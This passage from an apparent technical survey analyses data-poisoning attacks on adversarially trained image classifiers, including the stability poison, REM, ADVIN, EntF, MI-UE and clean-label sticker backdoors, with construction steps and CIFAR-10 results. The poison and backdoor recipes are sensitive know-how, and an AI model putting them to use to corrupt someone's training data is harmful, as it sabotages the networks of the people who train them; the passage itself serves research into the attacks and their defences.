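The stability poison lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 11.55 points and raised natural accuracy by 5.90. The standard deviations over the three runs were about one point, so chance does not explain either change. A developer who checked only natural accuracy would think the poisoned network was better.

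The other four rows support the defence. None of those poisons lowered AutoAttack accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and Huang and colleagues' poison had no measurable effect on it. This fits the earlier conclusion of Liu, Zhao and colleagues that adversarial training protects accuracy on both clean and adversarial images when the data contains unlearnable examples. That conclusion was reasonable for the poisons available at the time, but it failed once someone designed a poison to lower robust accuracy.

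Poisoning does much less damage on CIFAR-10 than the Gaussian model predicts. In that model, the poison cancels the whole training budget, and robust accuracy falls from 83.6% to 15.6%. On CIFAR-10, the network keeps three quarters of its robust accuracy, and its natural accuracy stays well below the 94.23% that standard training reaches on clean data. The poisoned network behaves more like one trained with a reduced budget than like one with no adversarial training. The theorems cover linear classifiers on a distribution with only two kinds of feature, so a partial match is about the most one could expect.

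A separate experiment supports the explanation that the poison makes networks rely on non-robust features. Tao and colleagues measured how useful the non-robust features in a trained network are:

1. For each training image, pick a class at random.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that the trained network favours that class.
3. Relabel the image with the chosen class. To a person the new label is usually wrong, and only the added non-robust features match it.
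4. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on ordinary ones.

The new classifier reached 27.46% accuracy when the perturbations came from PGD-AT on clean data and 56.77% when they came from PGD-AT on the poisoned data. The poisoned network had evidently learned non-robust features that predict the label far better, which explains both its higher natural accuracy and its lower robustness.

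The poison also lowered natural accuracy under standard training, from 94.23% to 75.92%, though the four earlier poisons lowered it much further, to between 8.60% and 22.72%. This could mislead a defender who tries standard training first and turns to adversarial training only if accuracy on trusted images is poor. The defender would see accuracy of about 76%, switch to PGD-AT, and see accuracy rise to 88%. The defence would appear to have worked, even though the network had lost a quarter of the robustness that PGD-AT normally gives.

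### Why a slightly robust reference model makes the strongest poison

Huang and colleagues' poison is also error-minimising, yet it did not reduce robust accuracy. The direction of the shift is therefore not enough to explain the damage, and the reference model seems to account for much of the difference in results.

In the Gaussian model, the natural classifier has some robustness because its weak features have an average of $\eta$, so they still point towards the correct label after any attack smaller than $\eta$. A deep network from standard training is usually less robust, and a very small perturbation can erase the patterns it relies on. If a poisoner strengthens such a pattern by eight levels and the inner attack removes eight levels, little may remain for the victim to learn.

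A reference model trained with a small budget relies on patterns that survive small perturbations. These are closer to the theory's weak features because they keep some predictive value after the inner attack cancels the poison but still fail under an 8/255 attack on a clean image. Tao and colleagues found that a reference budget of 2/255, a quarter of the poison budget, gave the strongest poison. Larger reference budgets probably work less well because the reference model then relies on features that also resist the test-time attack, and strengthening those does the victim little harm.

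Fowl and colleagues had also tried adversarially trained reference models and found the resulting poisons ineffective. But they used those models to make error-maximising perturbations, which the Gaussian model predicts will be harmless to adversarial training. The stability poison needs both the error-minimising direction and a slightly robust reference model.

A second poison with these two properties had a similar effect. Another group built REM, short for robust error-minimising noise, to lower natural accuracy despite adversarial training, and its perturbations also come from an adversarially trained network. The original REM paper did not measure robust accuracy. Tao and colleagues ran its published code and compared it with a stronger version of their own poison, which accounts for random image transformations when choosing each perturbation, as REM does:

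| Poison | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time to poison CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 85.63% | 35.40% | 33.09% | 1,350.5 minutes |
| Stability poison, stronger version | 87.60% | 34.89% | 32.79% | 35.8 minutes |

They describe their method as reliably more effective than REM because its AutoAttack score is 0.30 points lower. The standard deviations over three runs are 0.24 and 0.37, so the two are better regarded as equally strong. REM also did more damage under two of the other test-time attacks. The clear advantage of the stability poison is that it takes about a fortieth as long as REM.

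### Other datasets and architectures

The same pattern appeared on three other datasets. The table also includes error-maximising poisons made with the same slightly robust reference models, which isolates the effect of the direction. Each cell gives natural accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy after PGD-AT at 8/255:

| Dataset | Clean | Error-maximising | Error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
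| SVHN | 93.95% / 50.50% | 87.50% / 42.48% | 96.06% / 35.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% / 24.30% | 52.14% / 22.71% | 62.22% / 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% / 18.54% | 49.52% / 16.83% | 55.92% / 12.53% |

The error-minimising poison raised natural accuracy every time and removed between 23% and 32% of the AutoAttack accuracy. The error-maximising poison always damaged robustness less, as the theory predicts, but on SVHN it still lowered robust accuracy by eight points and natural accuracy by more than six.

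The poisoner does not need to know the victim's architecture. Tao and colleagues used perturbations from their ResNet-18 reference model to poison the training data for five other networks, from the small MobileNetV2 to a WideResNet-28-10. PGD-20 accuracy fell by 12.3 to 13.6 points on each, compared with 13.0 points on a ResNet-18. Natural accuracy rose in every case, by as much as ten points on VGG-16. The attack was about as effective on the other networks as on ResNet-18, which suggests that these architectures all learn similar non-robust features.

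### Repair with a training budget of 14/255

In theory, the necessary training budget is between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$. Tao and colleagues tried budgets from 8/255 to 16/255 on poisoned CIFAR-10, and PGD-AT worked best at 14/255. TRADES and MART also recovered with larger budgets. As an alternative to a larger budget, Tao and colleagues kept PGD-AT at 8/255 and added common image transformations, including Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies a preselected set of distortions. The test-time limit was always 8/255.

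| PGD-AT on poisoned CIFAR-10 | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| 8/255 with random noise | 87.62% | 36.25% |
| 8/255 with Cutout | 88.26% | 37.61% |
| 8/255 with AutoAugment | 86.24% | 35.07% |
| 8/255 with Gaussian smoothing | 83.95% | 40.07% |
| 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

Smoothing the images recovered less than half of the lost robust accuracy, and the other transformations did little. The larger budget raised robust accuracy to 48.63%, slightly above the 46.99% that PGD-AT at 8/255 reaches on clean data, but natural accuracy was about two points below its clean level. This result is better than the general guarantee, which at 14/255 covers test-time perturbations of only 6/255.

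The comparison cannot show whether the repair removes all the damage, because the two networks differ in both training data and perturbation budget. One trained on poisoned data at 14/255 and the other on clean data at 8/255. Separating the two effects would require a network trained on clean data at 14/255 and tested at 8/255, and the paper's text and tables report no such run. If the larger budget also improves robust accuracy on clean data, the poison may still be lowering the repaired network's robust accuracy by several points.

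Other studies on clean CIFAR-10 only partly fill the gap. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) raised the training budget by 10% and 20% while keeping the test limit at 8/255, and found that robust accuracy can improve marginally. This suggests the proper baseline is slightly above 46.99%, but the larger of those two budgets is only 9.6/255.

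*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) covers larger training budgets, but the training method changes along with the budget. Under GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack, accuracy at 8/255 was 49.57% for ATES trained at 10/255, 45.42% for FAT at 12/255, and 35.64% for TRADES at 16/255. The decline could come from the budgets or the methods, and these figures don't show which. If the budgets are responsible, a clean PGD-AT run at 14/255 might do no better than the repaired network, which would mean the repair is nearly complete.

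Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the repair lowers natural accuracy, that finding the right budget takes repeated training runs, and that large budgets can make learning harder. The search for a budget also requires clean images, because a defender who tunes it on poisoned validation data could choose one that is too small.

The training budget a defender needs depends on whether the goal is to preserve natural or robust accuracy. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) examined natural accuracy under availability poisons of 8/255. Accuracy stayed below 30% with training budgets of 2/255 or less, and adversarial training became effective at about 6/255. The paper's explanation is that the inner attack leaves too little of the poison for the classes to remain linearly separable. A defender facing an 8/255 poison may therefore need about 6/255 to preserve natural accuracy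 and about 14/255, more than the conventional 8/255, to preserve robust accuracy, although the two figures come from different poisons.

### Later attacks on robustness

All the equal-budget results so far come from one group's experiments, even those for REM, so independent tests matter. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) reused the stability poison, along with REM and several availability poisons, in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*. They mainly studied the robust generalisation gap, the difference between a network's adversarial risk on its training images and on new images from the same source. They proved an upper bound on this gap that depends on the data distribution. A poison that makes the data easier to fit under attack can lower the bound.

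Their experiments supported this. The stability poison, REM and Huang and colleagues' poison all narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, increasing the stability poison's budget narrowed the gap further and lowered robust test accuracy. Developers usually take a small gap as a sign that a network has not overfitted, but here a smaller gap came with a stronger attack.

In these experiments, Wang and colleagues trained at half the poison budget (4/255 against 8/255 on CIFAR-10), where even the guarantee for natural accuracy no longer applies. They also poisoned the test images to match the distribution in their theory. The results are consistent with the stability attack but do not independently show that a training budget equal to the poison budget is too small.

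*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes two other attacks on adversarial training. One alters a small fraction of the training images to control the prediction on a chosen input. The other attaches tiny stickers to training images to lower performance on all test data. Neither specifically aims, as the stability attack does, to lower robust accuracy while natural accuracy stays high.

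He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, did pursue that aim, mostly against standard training. Their poison keeps the loss low at each training image but makes it rise steeply nearby. To create it, they alternate between two steps:

1. Train a reference model on both the clean and the poisoned images.
2. Update the perturbations to lower the loss on the poisoned images and increase its curvature, measured by the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values.

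With a poison budget of only 3/255, a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet kept its natural accuracy of 72% but became easier to fool. The attack was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where the natural accuracy of a VGG16 network fell from 89% to 75%. The poisoned VGG16 was also more vulnerable to random Gaussian noise, which reduced its accuracy to 45%, compared with 80% for the clean network.

He et al. report that adversarial training is not entirely effective against this poison. They measure robustness by the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network, as a percentage of the size of the image. Under a one-step attack, this figure was 1.86% for a VGG16 with standard training on clean CIFAR-10, 0.58% after poisoning, and 0.71% with PGD-AT on the poisoned data.

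The last figure does not show how much robustness the poison removed from PGD-AT, because the comparison is with standard training on clean data rather than PGD-AT on clean data. The test-time attacks also seem to have been weak. The clean VGG16 with standard training kept 71% accuracy under the PGD attack, while Tao and colleagues measured 0% for a ResNet-18 trained the same way and attacked at 8/255. The results show that poison can make standard networks more fragile, but they are poor evidence about how it affects PGD-AT.

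## Poisons built to lower natural accuracy despite adversarial training

The stability attack removes robustness but leaves natural accuracy high. Other poisons are designed to lower natural accuracy, usually to keep photographs useless for training even when a company trains adversarially. The bound that Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 limits the damage such a poison can do when the training budget is at least as large as the poison budget. REM and ADVIN do most of their damage to natural accuracy when the training budget is smaller than the poison budget. EntF and MI-UE lower PGD-AT's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9 to 15 points even when both budgets are 8/255, and the bound allows drops of that size.

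### REM: minimising the loss that remains after the attack

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, started from the finding that Huang and colleagues' error-minimising poison fails against adversarial training. The poison keeps the loss low on the stored image but not on the perturbed version that PGD-AT uses. As Fu and colleagues increased the training budget, the loss curve for poisoned data rose until it matched the curve for clean data.

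Their remedy, robust error-minimising noise (REM), lowers the loss that remains after an attack. The method nests three optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|p_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{poison}}}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{ref}}} L(\theta,\,x_i+p_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The innermost maximization simulates a defender who attacks the poisoned image within a budget $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$. The middle minimization finds the poison $p_i$ that keeps the loss low despite that attack. The outer minimization trains the reference model on the resulting images.

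No formula gives the gradient of the inner maximum in the middle step, so Fu and colleagues first run PGD to find the attack, then hold it fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the poison. Ordinary random cropping and flipping made an early version ineffective, so the final method averages the gradient over several random transformations of each image.

The step that proves the 2021 bound also limits Fu and colleagues' method. If the poison budget $\epsilon_{\text{poison}}$ is no larger than $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$, the budget the poison is built to withstand, the simulated defender can undo the poison, so the attacked loss never falls below the ordinary loss on the clean image. Fu and colleagues conclude that $\epsilon_{\text{poison}}$ should exceed $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$.

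Zhu and colleagues tested REM on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a poison budget of 8/255. With a training budget of 4/255, PGD-AT reached 39.45% natural accuracy when trained on the poisoned data, compared with 89.77% when trained on clean data. At 6/255 it reached 81.91%, and at 8/255 it reached 85.99%, slightly above its clean score of 85.10%. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) introduced a follow-up method, SEM, which optimises the poison against random perturbations instead of adversarial ones. SEM lowered natural accuracy more than REM did at 4/255, to 29.77%, but had no real effect at 6/255, where accuracy was 86.82%.

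A data owner who uses REM to keep photographs from being used to train a recognition model would therefore fail against a defender who trains at 8/255. However, Tao and colleagues' stability experiments show that the resulting network would be more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### ADVIN: robust features of one fixed wrong class

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) introduces ADVIN, a method that instead pushes images towards a wrong class. It is based on two claims about what a poison needs to remain effective under the inner attack.

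Targeted perturbations made with a standard-trained ResNet-18 as the reference model had almost no effect on PGD-AT, while those made with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 lowered PGD-AT's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training discards non-robust features, so it also removes a poison made of such features.

The second claim is that every image of a class must move towards the same wrong class. Moving each image towards a random wrong class, the least likely class or the most easily confused one did little damage. Moving each class towards the next in a fixed cycle, or swapping neighbouring classes, lowered robust accuracy to between 30% and 35%. The network can learn that frog features mean "dog" if every dog photograph carries them, but it cannot learn such a rule if the added features vary from one dog photograph to the next.

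ADVIN combines the two ideas and trains its reference model from scratch:

1. Use targeted PGD to perturb each image so that the reference model assigns it the next class in the cycle.
2. Adversarially train the reference model to give the perturbed images that next class as their label.
3. Repeat until the model assigns the intended wrong class to 99% of the poisoned images.
4. Release the images with their original, correct labels.

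With a training budget of 8/255, this poison cut PGD-AT's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.14% to 56.52%, and its accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.71% to 0.57%. Natural accuracy fell by about 28 points on SVHN and by 11 on CIFAR-100. On a small face-recognition set with ten identities, it fell from 81.34% to 40.82%.

The evidence that robust features are necessary is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. When they gave the reference model standard training in step 2 instead of adversarial training, the poison still lowered natural accuracy by about 16 points and robust accuracy by about 46. Adversarial training in step 2 makes the poison stronger, but even without it, the alternating procedure causes most of the drop in robust accuracy.

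The budgets matter more for interpreting the result. ADVIN may change every colour value by 32 levels, four times what the defender's inner attack may change. Wang and colleagues also varied the training budget while keeping the poison at 32/255 and the test-time limit at 8/255:

| Training budget | Natural accuracy, clean data | Natural accuracy, ADVIN | PGD-20 accuracy, clean data | PGD-20 accuracy, ADVIN |
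|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62% | 18.05% | 29.26% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 90.17% | 22.16% | 41.05% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 56.52% | 51.71% | 0.57% |
| 16/255 | 67.94% | 67.36% | 52.54% | 44.25% |
| 32/255 | 34.50% | 32.53% | 29.38% | 27.83% |

With a training budget of 16/255, half the poison budget, the loss of natural accuracy shrank to 0.6 points. At 32/255 it was two points, which may be variation between runs. Robust accuracy recovered more slowly, and at 16/255 it was still eight points below its clean level. This fits the earlier finding that protecting robust accuracy takes a larger training budget than protecting natural accuracy.

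Matching the training budget to the poison budget helps the defender little, since PGD-AT at 32/255 is nearly useless even on clean data. The defender's best choice among the five budgets is 16/255, which gives 67.36% natural accuracy, 18 points below what PGD-AT at 8/255 reaches on clean data. ADVIN is therefore a serious attack wherever a poisoner can change pixels by up to 32/255. Wang and colleagues show that the subjects of the poisoned images remain recognisable, but a change of up to about an eighth of the full colour range is much easier to notice than one of 8/255, and a defender who looks at the images may discard them.

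In the clean PGD-20 column, doubling the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised accuracy by less than a point. If the same holds in Tao and colleagues' setup, their repair of the stability poison at 14/255 removed most of the damage. The training recipes differ, so this is only a rough check.

### EntF: blurring the boundaries between classes

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenged the consensus that a poison can hardly harm PGD-AT when the training budget is at least as large as the poison budget. Their poison, EntF (short for "entangled features"), uses the features $g(x)$ that a reference model computes for an image $x$ just before its final layer, and the average $\mu_k$ of those features over the images of each class $k$.

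Wen and colleagues provide two versions. EntF-push moves an image as far as possible from the centre of its own class:

$$\max_{\|p\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{poison}}}\|g(x+p)-\mu_y\|.$$

EntF-pull moves each image's features as close as possible to the centre of the nearest other class. In both cases the classes overlap more in the feature space, so the network learns less from the images about how to separate the classes.

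With both budgets at 8/255, Wen and colleagues reported that EntF lowered PGD-AT's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points. They equate this to discarding 83% of the training data, which is plausible, because Tao and colleagues' PGD-AT network lost 18 points when they removed 90% of the clean images. Zhu and colleagues measured a smaller drop when they ran EntF themselves, from 85.10% to 75.72%. That drop is still far larger than the 2.4 points from Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising poison, the most harmful of the older poisons in their comparison at this training budget.

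EntF hardly affects standard training, which still reached 91.96% accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' test, compared with 94.45% on clean data. According to Wen and colleagues, EntF affects standard and adversarial training differently because robust and non-robust features play different roles in poisoning each. They propose a hybrid poison to attack both.

Zhu and colleagues found that EntF lowered accuracy by 10.6 points at a training budget of 2/255 and 11.8 points at 4/255, slightly more than at 8/255. These results don't support their description of EntF as ineffective at small training budgets. It looks weak there only because other poisons do far more damage.

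### MI-UE: making each class look alike

Zhu and colleagues' own poison, MI-UE, comes from their explanation of unlearnable examples in terms of mutual information. Let $Z$ be a network's features for a clean image and $Z'$ its features for the poisoned version. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z,Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the poisoned features, and the second is what remains of it once the clean features are known. Mutual information is therefore low when the two sets of features have little to do with each other.

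Zhu and colleagues argue that a poisoner can lower it by making the poisoned features within each class less spread out, because less spread means a lower $H(Z')$. The main term of their loss for image $j$ is

$$\ell_j=\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\neq y_j}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}\right),$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between the features of poisoned images $j$ and $k$, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss is small when an image closely resembles others of its class and differs from the rest. A second, less important term penalises distance between features. MI-UE alternates between giving a reference model standard training on the poisoned images and using PGD to change the poison so that this loss falls. Poisoning CIFAR-10 took about 3.6 hours on one GPU.

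With a poison budget of 8/255, MI-UE reduced the natural accuracy of standard training to 9.95%. PGD-AT reached 17.39% at a training budget of 2/255, 31.79% at 4/255, 45.55% at 6/255 and 70.56% at 8/255. The scores at 6/255 and 8/255 are well below those for REM and SEM. They are also surprising given ADVIN, because MI-UE never simulates an adversarial attack and its reference model is not adversarially trained. An adversarially trained reference model is evidently not the only way to build a poison that remains effective against PGD-AT.

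Other defences do better against MI-UE. Zhu and colleagues found that the accuracy of standard training recovered to 81.35% when the images were compressed first, and to 86.18% when a diffusion model cleaned them. Both scores are more than ten points above PGD-AT's at 8/255, although neither defence is meant to make the network robust to test-time attacks.

### Does mutual information explain the damage?

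A weak point in the derivation is that Zhu and colleagues treat $H(Z'\mid Z)$ as a constant while they shrink the spread of the poisoned features, although the two are linked. If every poisoned feature is multiplied by 0.1, for example, the spread shrinks and $H(Z')$ falls, but $H(Z'\mid Z)$ falls by the same amount, so the mutual information does not change. The theorem does not rule out this particular problem, but MI-UE mostly avoids it because its loss compares the directions of the features and ignores their lengths.

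A second theorem gives an upper bound on the error on clean images, which rises as mutual information falls. The theorem relies on several assumptions, including that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The error itself need not rise with the bound, so the case for the explanation depends mainly on the measurements.

Those measurements fit standard training much better than adversarial training. The table shows the estimated mutual information between clean and poisoned features, alongside natural accuracy:

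| Training data | Standard training: information | Standard training: accuracy | PGD-AT: information | PGD-AT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.712 | 94.45% | 0.704 | 85.10% |
| Random noise | 0.675 | 94.11% | 0.652 | 85.07% |
| Error-minimising (Huang and colleagues) | 0.640 | 24.17% | 0.631 | 84.57% |
| REM | 0.629 | 22.94% | 0.640 | 85.99% |
| MI-UE | 0.497 | 9.95% | 0.613 | 70.56% |

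Huang and colleagues' poison lowers the estimate by about 0.07 under both standard training and PGD-AT, while accuracy falls by 70 points under standard training and by half a point under PGD-AT. The two networks compute different features, so the comparison is rough, but a drop of about 0.07 in the estimate clearly does not determine how much accuracy falls.

The rank correlation of 0.78 between falls in mutual information and falls in accuracy applies to standard training. For PGD-AT, the figures that Zhu and colleagues report for nine poisons give a rank correlation of only about 0.13. Most of those poisons barely change PGD-AT's accuracy, so their order is largely noise. The evidence for a link under PGD-AT therefore rests on MI-UE, which has the largest falls in both mutual information and accuracy. EntF would be the natural second test because it also lowers PGD-AT's accuracy at 8/255,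 but the comparison does not include it.

### The Bayes-error poison and its baseline

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to make the classes overlap so much that no classifier can separate them. The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on it:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)\right].$$

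If 70% of the inputs that look exactly like $x$ are cats and 30% are dogs, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so the method estimates each image's label probabilities from the labels of similar images, measuring similarity on the features of a ResNet-18. It then perturbs the images using projected gradient ascent to raise the estimated error. On CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 8/255, this increased the estimated error from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

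The theorem is weaker than the word "provably" in the title suggests. It shows that, with a small enough step size, the estimated Bayes error of the training set does not fall. It does not show that a network trained on the set will do badly on clean test images, which come from a different distribution. Even if the estimated error of 0.2453 is accurate, the best classifier would still label about 75% of the poisoned images correctly. Standard training on those images gave 28.12% accuracy on clean ones, so something other than the Bayes error must account for most of the drop in accuracy.

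Under PGD-AT, the network reached 74.5% accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 21.5% lower than training on the original examples. Their baseline is standard training on clean data, which scored 95.12%, so the gap is 20.6 percentage points, or 21.7% in relative terms, close to the published figure.

PGD-AT would have lost much of that accuracy even without poison. Four of the clean PGD-AT runs discussed so far, all with a ResNet-18 at 8/255, scored between 82.17% and 85.18%. Compared with those runs, the poison accounts for about 8 to 11 points of the loss and adversarial training itself for the other 10 to 13. However, Zhang and colleagues do not state the training budget in their account of the experiment. If it was 4/255, where Zhu and colleagues' clean network scored 89.77%, the poison would account for about 15 points, but the budget would be too small for the 2021 bound to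 apply.

### Which results test the 2021 bound

An experiment can contradict the bound only if its training budget is at least as large as the poison budget. The table gives natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT. The figures for REM, EntF and MI-UE come from Zhu and colleagues.

| Poison | Poison budget | Training budget | Clean data | Poisoned data | Change in points | Does the bound apply? |
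|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 8/255 | 4/255 | 89.77% | 39.45% | −50.32 | No |
| REM | 8/255 | 8/255 | 85.10% | 85.99% | +0.89 | Yes |
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 8/255 | 85.14% | 56.52% | −28.62 | No |
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 32/255 | 34.50% | 32.53% | −1.97 | Yes |
| EntF | 8/255 | 8/255 | 85.10% | 75.72% | −9.38 | Yes |
| MI-UE | 8/255 | 6/255 | 87.54% | 45.55% | −41.99 | No |
| MI-UE | 8/255 | 8/255 | 85.10% | 70.56% | −14.54 | Yes |
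| Bayes error | 8/255 | Not stated | Not stated | 74.5% | Unknown | Unknown |

All the drops of more than 15 points come from experiments with a training budget below the poison budget. ADVIN's result at 8/255 is consistent with the bound because the poison was four times the size of the training budget, so the inner attack could not reach the clean image. The network classified over 95% of the poisoned training images correctly under attack, but only 56.52% of clean test images. With equal budgets, it would have had to do at least as well on the clean originals of the training images as on the poisoned versions under attack, and the low test accuracy would be very hard to explain.

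EntF and MI-UE substantially lower natural accuracy at equal budgets. The bound allows this because it only guarantees that natural accuracy is at least as high as robust accuracy on the poisoned data, which can be far lower than 85%. For MI-UE, the bound implies that a perfect attacker with a budget of 8/255 could fool the network on at least 29% of new images poisoned in the same way. The results would cast doubt on the theorem only if measured robust accuracy on such images exceeded 70.56% under a near-perfect attack.

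This also explains why REM fails where EntF succeeds. REM is designed to lower the adversarial loss on the poisoned data, and at equal budgets a low adversarial loss guarantees a low clean loss. EntF makes the poisoned classes harder to separate, which keeps the adversarial loss high and the guarantee weak.

A variation on the Gaussian model shows how that costs natural accuracy. Keep the strong feature with an average of 1, but replace the weak features with 2,000 medium ones that average 0.03 in the direction of the label. Let $\sigma=1$, and give the poisoner and the defender budgets of 0.02 each. The poisoner shifts every feature towards the wrong class, as EntF-pull roughly does:

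1. On clean data, the inner attack lowers a medium feature's average from 0.03 to 0.01. The feature still points towards the correct label, so adversarial training uses it, and natural accuracy is 92.9%.
2. On poisoned data, the average is 0.01 before the inner attack and $-0.01$ after it. Adversarial training now gives the medium features no weight, and natural accuracy falls to 84.1%.
3. Standard training on the same poisoned data has no inner attack to contend with. The average stays at 0.01, the classifier keeps the features, and natural accuracy is 92.9%, compared with 95.3% for standard training on clean data.

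The poison destroys features whose strength lies between one and two times the common budget. The original Gaussian model has no such features, so it predicts that error-maximising poisons are harmless to PGD-AT. Real images probably contain many of them.

By the same reasoning as in the example, a larger training budget should make this kind of poison more harmful, because the inner attack then removes still more features. Zhu and colleagues found this with EntF, where natural accuracy falls steadily from 91.96% under standard training to 81.38% at a training budget of 2/255 and 75.72% at 8/255. With MI-UE, it rises from 9.95% to 70.56% over the same range. A defender who cares only about natural accuracy would therefore do better with standard training against EntF and a large training budget against MI-UE, but needs some trusted clean images to find out which case applies.

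## Whether adversarial training makes backdoors easier or harder to plant

The poisons discussed so far alter most or all of the training images to reduce a network's accuracy. A backdoor attacker usually adds a trigger, such as a small sticker, to only a small fraction of the images, so that the trained network assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger on images from any class and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts it only on images already in the target class, so every label stays correct. The usual measure of both is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class.

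Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) made networks easier to backdoor.

### Stickers work better on adversarially trained networks

Weng and colleagues used a deliberately weak clean-label attack. It pasted a sticker into the bottom-right corner of the image, without the second trained model that earlier clean-label attacks used to make the trigger easier to learn. The sticker covered 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 21×21 pixels on ImageNet. The perturbation budget for adversarial training was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

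| Dataset | Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | PGD-AT | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | PGD-AT | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

They describe the poison rate as 5% of the training examples, all from the target class. On ImageNet this cannot mean 5% of the whole dataset, because each of the 1,000 classes has only about 0.1% of the images. They probably mean 5% of the target class, which on CIFAR-10 would be 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set.

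The attack also survived changes that made the trigger harder to notice. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Version of the attack | Success, standard training | Success, PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 sticker, 5% poisoned | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| 1×1 sticker | 31.1% | 69.8% |
| 3×3 sticker, 1% poisoned | 15.2% | 88.9% |
| 3×3 sticker in a random corner | 31.4% | 95.1% |
| Blue channel set to zero in one region | 33.5% | 72.4% |
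| Watermark | 84.2% | 90.9% |

Interval bound propagation, another method for training robust networks, also made backdoor attacks more successful. It trains a network so that there are provable limits on how much small perturbations can change its output. On CIFAR-10 with a 0.5% poison rate, it raised attack success from 81.8% to 100% but cut natural accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%.

In the paper's supplement, Weng and colleagues replaced PGD with a one-step attack during adversarial training, and the backdoor's success rate on ImageNet rose only to 18.8%, compared with 65.4% for PGD-AT. Limiting the perturbations by their $\ell_2$ norm or doubling the network's width made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the success rate stayed above 99%.

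### The trigger as a robust feature

Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the features each kind of training favours. Adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features, so the network relies more on patterns that small perturbations cannot erase. A sticker is such a pattern, and the attacker has made it a near-perfect sign of the target class. They support this explanation with saliency maps, which show how strongly a prediction responds to each pixel. On ImageNet examples, the adversarially trained network's maps followed visible shapes more closely than the standard network's.

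The clean-label setting probably matters here. A standard network can recognise a poisoned photograph of a frog by its content, without relying much on the sticker. In PGD-AT, the inner attack weakens much of the evidence in the photograph but can barely alter the sticker, which then becomes one of the few reliable clues to the label.

In training, a trigger's robustness depends on whether a perturbation within the budget can remove it, not on whether people notice it. The blue-channel trigger therefore fits this account, although Weng and colleagues call it non-robust because people hardly notice it. Setting a blue value of 120 to zero changes it by 120 levels, which an inner attack limited to eight levels cannot undo, and PGD-AT more than doubled the trigger's success on CIFAR-10.

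They also found that adversarial training changes how well backdoor defences work. Spectral signatures, a method that removes images that cause unusual internal activations, lowered the attack's success rate on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network only from 99.9% to 97.1%. Neural Cleanse reconstructs possible triggers from the finished network and trains it to ignore them. It cut the success rate of a complex watermark from 92.7% to 1.2% after PGD-AT, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% after standard training.

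In these comparisons, the standard networks faced dirty-label attacks and the adversarially trained ones faced clean-label attacks, so either the training or the labels could explain the differences.

### Why a visible patch falls outside the bound

Tao and colleagues' protective bound requires the clean image to lie within the training budget of the poisoned one. A sticker breaks that condition by a wide margin. If it changes a pixel value from 120 to 255, the difference is 135 levels, compared with a training budget of eight. The limit applies to each value separately, so a 3×3 sticker exceeds it even though it alters only 27 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A dirty-label attack also breaks the bound's other condition, that the labels are correct.

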